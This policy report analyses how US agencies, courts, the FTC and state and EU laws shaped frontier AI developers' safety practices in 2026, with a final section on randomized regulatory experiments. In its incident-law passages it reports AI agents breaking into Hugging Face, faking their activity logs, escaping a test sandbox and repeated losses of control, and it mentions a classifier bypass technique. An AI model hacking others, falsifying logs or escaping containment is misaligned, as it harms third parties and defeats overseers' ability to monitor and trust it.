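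The directive also came after the government had helped test Fable 5's filters in the weeks before launch, alongside Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms. Cooperating on testing evidently didn't protect a developer from a later order. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days earlier, didn't either, since its clause against mandatory licensing did not limit officials' other powers.

### What Anthropic changed to regain access

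Anthropic complied and negotiated. The government let it restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the past two weeks working with the company. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped a licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The controls had put Anthropic's models under something close to a licensing regime for 18 days, although Congress has never passed one.

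The clearest change was a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic trained it to recognize the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it stops the technique more than 99% of the time. Even at a 1% failure rate, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, if each attempt were independent. The company says that anything that gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also monitors use of the model and keeps customer data for 30 days to study new bypasses.

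The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. Suppose Harbour AI's customers send a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Harbour then widens the filter so that it blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. The filter now blocks nine more harmful requests a day, but also about 20,000 more harmless ones. Whether that makes sense depends on how much damage those nine requests could do.

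If Anthropic was right that the bypass added nothing to what other models offered, the recall disrupted its customers for very little extra safety. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the filters from before and after the change, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. That reflects well on the new filters, but it also makes it harder to see why the old ones justified a recall.

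Anthropic also promised to give government officials expanded access, before broad release, to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would tell officials about significant bypasses, share its threat reports with them before publication, and provide computing power for government research. The list contains no deadlines or amounts, and Anthropic describes it as a mix of new proposals and work already under way. Its government partners had been testing models before release for nearly two years.

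The directive almost certainly caused the worldwide shutdown, because Anthropic had launched the models three days earlier and protested when it withdrew them. The directive's role in the new classifier is less clear. Anthropic would probably have fixed the bypass anyway after reading Amazon's report, though perhaps more slowly and with less inconvenience to customers.

The company also began drafting a common scale for judging bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. An agreed scale would give officials a standard to cite the next time they want to suspend a model. But the developers writing it would benefit from low scores, so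 officials would need to check the scoring themselves.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

OpenAI was also under pressure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the company had been asked to limit GPT-5.6, its latest model, to vetted partners. Anthropic had just lost its best product overnight, so even a polite request would have carried weight with OpenAI.

A staged release would not prove that OpenAI was complying with the officials' request, because developers also stage releases for their own reasons. Anthropic did so with Mythos in the spring, and OpenAI did so with Astra's hacking abilities in September. To measure the request's effect, a researcher would need OpenAI's release plan from before the request.

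There is little other evidence that developers changed their plans because of what happened to Anthropic. Google is cooperating on the severity scale, but that work doesn't commit it to delay a model or hand one over earlier. Officials agreed terms for early access with the large developers in August and kept the terms private, so developers in general could have moved towards earlier access without outsiders noticing.

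### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

In the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, officials wanted the company to remove limits. The facts below come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed military customers some uses that it forbade to others, such as offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do or enforce the limits by technical means. The Department of Defense had not treated them as a security risk when it cleared the company for top-secret work or gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

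That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. It also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created mainly with foreign saboteurs in mind. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act instead, the law behind Biden's reporting duty, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. The court noted that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential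 to national security.

Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, even those unrelated to defence. Formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, the department's negotiator had emailed Amodei a new draft contract, saying they were "very close". By April, senior officials were discussing how the government could work with Anthropic on Mythos.

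Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause development on the same day as Hegseth's ultimatum. It cited competition and political conditions for giving up that limit, but kept two others at the risk of losing its government business. A single score for how careful Anthropic was that week would not show this difference.

### Two courts and two statutes

The department had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in the case under section 3252 of the military code, which concerns the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government had justified the designation only with a four-page memo, and had since retreated from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. Lin found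 that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition, that the department had denied it a fair process, and that officials had unlawfully retaliated against it for criticizing them. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that she granted a permanent injunction.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one. Its case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which also covers the risk that someone might "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic read "manipulate" as requiring malice, but the majority did not, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can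 Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so the department could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse something the military needed.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because it attributed the designation to the failed contract talks, not to Anthropic's criticism. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that a company that openly enforces its own limits does not pose the kind of risk the statute covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

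The Pentagon can still remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, because only one designation has to stand. Other agencies can still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

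### The price of keeping a limit

Anthropic's refusal shows that a developer can keep its own limits against the government's wishes, at least if it is large and has many other customers. Anthropic told the appeals court it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but it still sold shares to the public in November. A smaller company could find refusing much harder. Harbour could afford to refuse if it earned 5% of its revenue from defence work, but Lantern AI might go bankrupt if it earned 60% that way.

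Refusing also gives rivals an opportunity. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A developer that expects a competitor to take the contract may decide that refusing would cost it money without changing what the military does.

The department had a reasonable argument for wanting a supplier without such limits. Commanders need to know that a system will work when they use it, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how to fight a war. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked. But in his announcement, Hegseth went much further than ending a contract and tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that does business with the military.

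The appeals court's reasoning could also affect how developers design safeguards. The court counted Claude's trained refusals against Anthropic, though developers use such refusals to stop people getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* summarizes their warning that companies can't keep their safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. Their warning is a prediction, and many of them served in administrations opposed to Trump. If they are right, later Pentagon contracts will probably contain fewer limits on use, and developers that depend on military work will probably have weakened their limits the most.

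The two disputes pushed Anthropic in opposite directions. In February it lost government work because it wanted to restrict how people used Claude, and in June it had to restrict its model further before it could resume sales. A developer that simply did what officials wanted would therefore become more or less careful depending on which department was asking.

### The FTC inquiry

*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the FTC was investigating both companies, and an FTC official confirmed an inquiry to Reuters that day. On 14 October the commission sent them civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas for gathering evidence before a possible lawsuit. A spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

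Most of what is known about the scope comes from one unnamed source quoted in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC plans to make senior executives testify and will later send demands to other AI organizations. The mix of security records and marketing suggests that investigators want to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Outside auditors have tried to do this with published documents, but the FTC can demand internal ones, which could reveal whether staff skipped a test or managers ignored a warning.

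The commission's consumer-protection powers fit these incidents imperfectly, because the main victim of OpenAI's July break-in was Hugging Face, not ChatGPT users. Lawyers could argue that OpenAI misled its customers about safety, or that careless testing exposed consumers' data. Either argument would depend on facts that are not yet public.

The inquiry may already be influencing the companies. Executives who expect to testify have a reason to keep better records and fix known problems, but also to write fewer frank emails about risks. Any such change would be hard to separate from the effects of other pressure that autumn. On the day the FTC sent its demands, for example, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

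A week earlier, the Super Intelligence Force had responded to Anthropic's misuse of government systems by announcing that all developers must report and fix incidents immediately. Curi calls this an industry-wide mandate, but Congress has passed no such requirement, and the force's charter lists it as a question to study. Developers might still comply, because the FTC's chair sits on the force and can investigate them.

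### Leverage without a new statute

| Intervention | Legal authority | Notice | Stated standard | Way to challenge it | Effect on conduct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 directive, June 2026 | Export controls | None | None given | Very limited court review; Anthropic negotiated | Models withdrawn; stricter filter and promises of early access | Anthropic |
| Request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6, by July 2026 | None reported | Not known | Vetted partners only | No order to challenge | Unclear | Sobhan |
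| Supply-chain designation, March 2026 | Two procurement laws | Three-day ultimatum | Permit all lawful uses | Appeal to the department, then the courts | Anthropic kept its limits and lost defence work | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| FTC inquiry, demands sent October 2026 | Consumer protection law | Inquiry public two weeks before the demands | No unfair or deceptive practices | Ask the FTC to narrow a demand; the FTC needs a court to enforce it | None visible yet | Curi |

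The government had the most immediate effect where the company had the least chance to object. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary court review, and every day of delay cost Anthropic sales, so negotiating made more sense than suing. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic could sue and could do without the contract, and it did not give in. These differences suggest that a developer's response depends on what officials ask for, how much of its business they can stop, and how soon a judge can intervene. Two cases are far too few to test this, particularly because Anthropic cared much more about its limits on use than about keeping a slightly narrower filter.

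The cases show that federal officials can take a frontier model off the market within hours, without a new statute or a public finding that it is dangerous, since one clear example is enough to establish this. Developers have to plan for this power even if officials seldom use it. The blocking powers proposed in Congress would therefore put limits and procedures on something officials can already do in some form.

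The two best-documented cases are weak evidence of how developers usually respond to pressure from officials. Anthropic is the target in both, and it is unusual in that it often publishes its disagreements and has enough money for two lawsuits at once. Conflicts are also more likely to become public than quiet compliance. If officials made ten quiet requests and developers accepted nine, outsiders might hear only about the tenth and conclude that developers usually resist. To estimate the usual response, researchers would need a list of officials' requests, including those that companies accepted without complaint, and each company's release plans before the requests were made.

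## Comparisons with state and European law

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union passed laws while the federal government relied mostly on voluntary promises. If binding rules keep developers careful, these laws should have done so even when federal policy was most permissive. So far the laws have kept some developers publishing safety frameworks, but developers still choose most of the commitments they make in them.

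### The four laws

California's SB 53 turned the voluntary framework into a legal duty. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new model by the day it deploys the model. Google's 2023 promise to the White House had no such deadline, so its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro could come late.

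New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. New York's version was originally harsher, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any after that. An amendment cut both limits by nine tenths, to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But New York gives its financial regulator broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois went furthest by requiring a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a first. CSIS reports that legislators in California and New York both included outside evaluation in drafts of their bills and then removed it.

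The EU AI Act applies stricter duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details, and developers can sign it to show that they comply. The code also covers large-scale manipulation of people, which the state laws leave out. OpenAI had made testing for disinformation optional under its voluntary policy in April 2025, but by signing the code that summer, it took on a duty to assess its most capable models for harmful manipulation.

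| Law | In force | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; report critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation | AGORA |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports due in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | CSIS; Morrison Foerster |
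| SB 315 (Illinois) | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Latham & Watkins |
| EU AI Act | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU AI Act |

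Harbour AI, with sales of $2 billion a year, could face a fine of up to $60 million in Europe but only $1 million for a single violation in California.

Smaller developers face even less risk of a fine under California's SB 53. A developer counts as large only if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Lantern AI, with about $300 million, would have to publish basic facts about each model and report critical incidents, but it could not be fined under SB 53's penalty clause for failing to do so, because that clause applies only to large developers. The federal bill H.R. 9925, by contrast, would require Lantern to have a framework and a yearly audit.

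### What developers did as the laws arrived

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole European code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

Meta did not sign the code, yet its grade in the latest AI Safety Index rose slightly, while xAI's fell. Mistral, a full signatory, still had no published framework in June 2026. It may have complied anyway, because the code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office but asks for much less publication. These cases don't show that signing made companies more careful, though they are too few to show that it had no effect.

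Anthropic published its compliance framework for California's SB 53 on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the company described the law as formalizing practices that responsible laboratories already followed. If so, SB 53 was more likely to keep developers from cutting back on those practices than to make them adopt new ones. OpenAI (2026) published a similar document, its Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May.

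Both companies kept their older policies as separate, voluntary documents, which can contain stricter promises than the law demands. Anthropic wrote in December that SB 53 would stop companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". Two months later it openly withdrew its general promise to pause. SB 53 would not have prevented this even if the promise had been in the framework the law requires, because a company can weaken that framework as long as it publishes a justification.

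SB 53 did create one duty that the 2023 promises lacked. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another "reasonable schedule". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that developers also have wide discretion over the contents. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether the duty has made developers more careful.

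### The first alleged breach

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, which had earlier criticized the frameworks promised in Seoul, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards its own framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research.

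Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such independence. The state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

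Good faith would help OpenAI with only part of such a case. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it honestly and reasonably, but has no similar exception for failing to follow its own framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework required. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warned that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

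The dispute also gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose Harbour's framework states that staff "will test every model on twenty replica networks". If they test one on only nineteen, Harbour has broken the law. If the framework instead states that staff "will carry out appropriate testing", the Attorney General would struggle to prove a breach. The European code reduces this problem by specifying how developers should manage each risk as well as what a framework has to cover, whereas California's law only lists the topics.

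### The incident that California's law missed

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. OpenAI had disclosed the attack voluntarily.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, the theft of model weights and loss of control, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A third is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law uses the same thresholds of death, injury and damage as H.R. 9925. The attack fell far short of all three definitions. Even if thieves copied all of Harbour's weights, Harbour would not have to report the theft to California under the first definition until someone was injured or killed.

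The fourth kind comes closer, covering a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law exempts tests "designed to elicit this behavior". This exception looks narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests. The article describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive their developer. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. A prosecutor could argue that this deception fell outside the exception, but would still have to show that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

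Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after OpenAI and others opposed it. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's proposal would cover conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise that organization's confidential information, which would include the Hugging Face attack. It would probably not cover another incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, because the escape did not expose anyone else's confidential information.

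Nobody outside the state government knows how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first anonymized summary is not due until January 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

An investigation under older laws produced more information. California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 1 October (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company in November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of withholding details of those incidents.

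The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has cooperated with the state. No court has yet tested either side's account. But if the figure of 80 is right, SB 53's definition of an incident leaves out most of what officials would want to know.

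### When one rule covers every market

A developer that sells in several places can follow the strictest rule everywhere or keep a separate practice in each. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the first outcome the "Brussels effect" in 2012, because companies often apply European standards worldwide. They do so when the European market is too valuable to leave and a separate version would cost more than it saves.

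Suppose European law makes Harbour spend an extra $8 million on testing a model. American customers get the same model, so Harbour has no reason to repeat or skip those tests for them, and it can use the results in every report it publishes. Harbour also has reason to secure the model's weights everywhere, because protecting them in one data centre does little good if another holds an unprotected copy.

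A stricter filter is different because it could annoy customers. Suppose it would cost Harbour 2% of its sales wherever it was used, and a quarter of Harbour's $2 billion in yearly sales are European. Using the filter only in Europe would cost $10 million a year, and using it everywhere would cost $40 million. If maintaining two versions costs $5 million a year, Harbour saves $25 million by using the strict filter only in Europe. It would use the strict filter everywhere only if maintaining two versions cost more than $30 million.

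Developers can also treat jurisdictions differently by withholding a product from one of them. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not offer some of its Llama models in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Its main concern was data protection law, not the AI Act. The decision denied Europeans access without making the models safer for Americans.

The published documents look more like the first case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its framework under the European code, so American and European readers get the same text. The EU's AI Office can see more than the American or European public can.

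Developers would find it much harder to follow different safety practices in different US states. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a developer couldn't avoid it just by moving its engineers elsewhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states' laws have become a national standard in practice.

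In incident reporting, the strictest rule can determine what a developer does in practice. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 Harbour discovers an incident that counts under both California and New York law and poses no further immediate danger. California would give Harbour until 16 March to report it, but New York's 72-hour deadline would fall on 4 March. Once Harbour has written the New York report, sending much the same one to California takes almost no extra work.

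This overlap also makes the laws' effects difficult to measure. The same few companies are subject to all of them at once, so researchers cannot observe how OpenAI would behave without SB 53. Hardly any company near California's $500 million revenue threshold trains frontier models, so comparing companies just above and below it would reveal little.

### The order against state laws

In 2025, Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Trump then tried to remove those rules without an act of Congress, through an executive order on 11 December. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's aim of a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones".

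On 9 January 2026, the Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force that the order called for. According to an internal memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is overridden by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

Creating the task force did not change any company's legal duties. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts it with airline deregulation, where Congress barred states from regulating fares and routes. Here the Commerce Department has to identify burdensome laws and refer them to the task force, which then has to persuade a judge. Its arguments against SB 53 look weak. No federal safety regulation for frontier models exists to override the law, and in 2023 the Supreme Court let California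 ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to deny states with "onerous" AI laws some of the funds left over from a federal broadband programme, and other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants. MS NOW's *Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI* quotes the response of Colorado's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, that the president had no authority to punish states this way without Congress. Weiser promised to sue if Colorado lost funding.

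These threats did not stop the states that were writing frontier AI laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following July. Hochul softened New York's law in March, but she had already agreed the changes with legislators in December. She said they were needed because the bill was too vague, and developers had been lobbying against it for months. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that Meta opposed the bill through several industry groups. The order may have strengthened Hochul's negotiating position, but little evidence suggests that it caused the amendment.

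SB 53 took effect on schedule, and California was still monitoring companies' compliance with its laws in October 2026. By then federal priorities had also begun to shift. The Justice Department had organized in January to fight state AI rules. In November it set up a separate task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, as Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

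No developer is known to have changed a safety commitment because of the order. Anthropic published its SB 53 framework eight days after Trump signed the order. The closest evidence of an effect came in February, when Anthropic cited the "anti-regulatory political climate" in withdrawing its promise to pause. The company may have had the order in mind, but it did not name it. Despite the order, developers had good reason to keep complying with state law, which binds them until a court or Congress overrides it.

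### For and against a single national rule

When Trump signed the order, he argued that companies could not compete with China if they needed 50 different approvals. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) counted at least 38 states with AI laws. Few of those laws concern frontier safety. The three main frontier laws are nearly the same, and none of them requires a state's approval before release.

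The direct cost of several similar laws is small for a large developer. If each one cost Harbour $1 million a year in staff and legal fees, three would take less than 0.1% of its $4 billion in yearly AI spending, and fifty would take slightly more than 1%. Contradictory laws would be a more serious problem, because spending more would not help Harbour comply. It could not obey both laws if one state required it to publish the results of its break-in tests and another banned publication because it could help attackers.

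Some arguments for a national rule are stronger than the one about paperwork costs. Federal agencies have classified intelligence about attackers that a state emergency office lacks. A national law would also give voters in the other 47 states a say over rules that affect them. In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties also urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

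Congress could replace the only binding American rules with weaker ones. If it only required developers to publish frameworks and overrode the states' other requirements, Illinois's audits would disappear before the first one began in 2028. Waiting for Congress has also worked poorly. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom opposing SB 1047 and called the risks it addressed "hypothetical". One of them, Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the Hugging Face attack that he did not regret opposing the bill, because federal regulation would be better, but Congress had still not passed any.

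OpenAI advocates "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that Congress later makes national. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

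SB 53 offers a partial solution by letting California designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own. A developer that follows the federal standard then counts as complying with the state's, so it still has to report incidents but doesn't have to report them twice. Congress could do something similar for frameworks and audits by overriding a state law only where the federal rule is at least as strict. Whether federal law was only a minimum or also a maximum would still matter when the next gap appeared. California could extend its reporting rules to incidents like the Hugging Face attack by itself if federal law were only a minimum, but would otherwise have to wait for Congress.

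## Experiments and surveys on how firms respond to rules

State and European laws leave researchers without a good comparison group of unregulated AI developers. Researchers in other fields have avoided this problem by choosing at random which firms face a rule, or by finding a rule that treats nearly identical firms differently. If the two groups then behave differently, the rule is very probably the cause. These studies looked at factories, warehouses and ordinary businesses, not frontier developers, but they cover inspections, outside auditors and publicity, which federal officials are using or considering for AI.

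### Random inspections in California

Safety inspectors usually visit the workplaces that worry them most, so inspected workplaces can have more accidents than others even if inspections work. California's regulator chose some of its inspections at random, which removes this problem. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

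According to a Department of Labor review, the researchers compared changes over time at inspected workplaces with changes at other workplaces. Suppose injuries fell from 100 to 82 at the inspected workplaces and from 100 to 90 at the others. The researchers would attribute only the difference between 82 and 90 to the inspections, because the rest of the fall would have happened anyway.

Levine (2012) told a House committee that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs than the comparison group. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, credit ratings, jobs, wages or a firm's chance of staying in business. With 818 workplaces, the study could have missed a small harm of this kind, but a large one is unlikely.

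The lower compensation costs may help explain why a single visit had an effect. Injuries cost employers money, so employers gain from fixing a hazard that an inspector points out. A developer has less to gain from fixing a weakness in its model if most of the damage would fall on outsiders, such as a power company that someone uses the model to attack. An inspector who only pointed out the weakness might therefore achieve less than California's inspectors did.

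### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

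Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They assigned about half the plants at random to new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could not shop around for a lenient one or dismiss one that reported bad news.
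- A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee of about $900. Plants under the old rules reported paying about $480, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. At the old price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plants. Auditors knew that this could happen, but not where.
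- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

To measure auditors' honesty under the old rules, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that had kept them. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants just below the limit, compared with 19% in the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

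The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at plants under the new rules. This is good evidence that the rules changed auditors' behaviour, rather than just attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and here it was often large compared with the legal limit. For one measure of organic waste in water, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment, and the limit was 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations on that measure would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the limit.

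Part of the estimated reduction in pollution depends on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to about 0.11 standard deviations, although they thought the high readings were genuine. Water pollution fell, but there was no clear change in air pollution.

The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because mainly the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. They had the most reason to, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant's reading was above the limit but less than 1.5 times it, and in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit. More honest reports therefore changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

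Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, because the pollution auditors reported jumped when the bonus began at the start of the second year. But the bonus began at every plant under the new rules at once, so this comparison is weaker than the main experiment. They also warn that the benefits might fade over a longer period if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

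### Why doubling inspections did little

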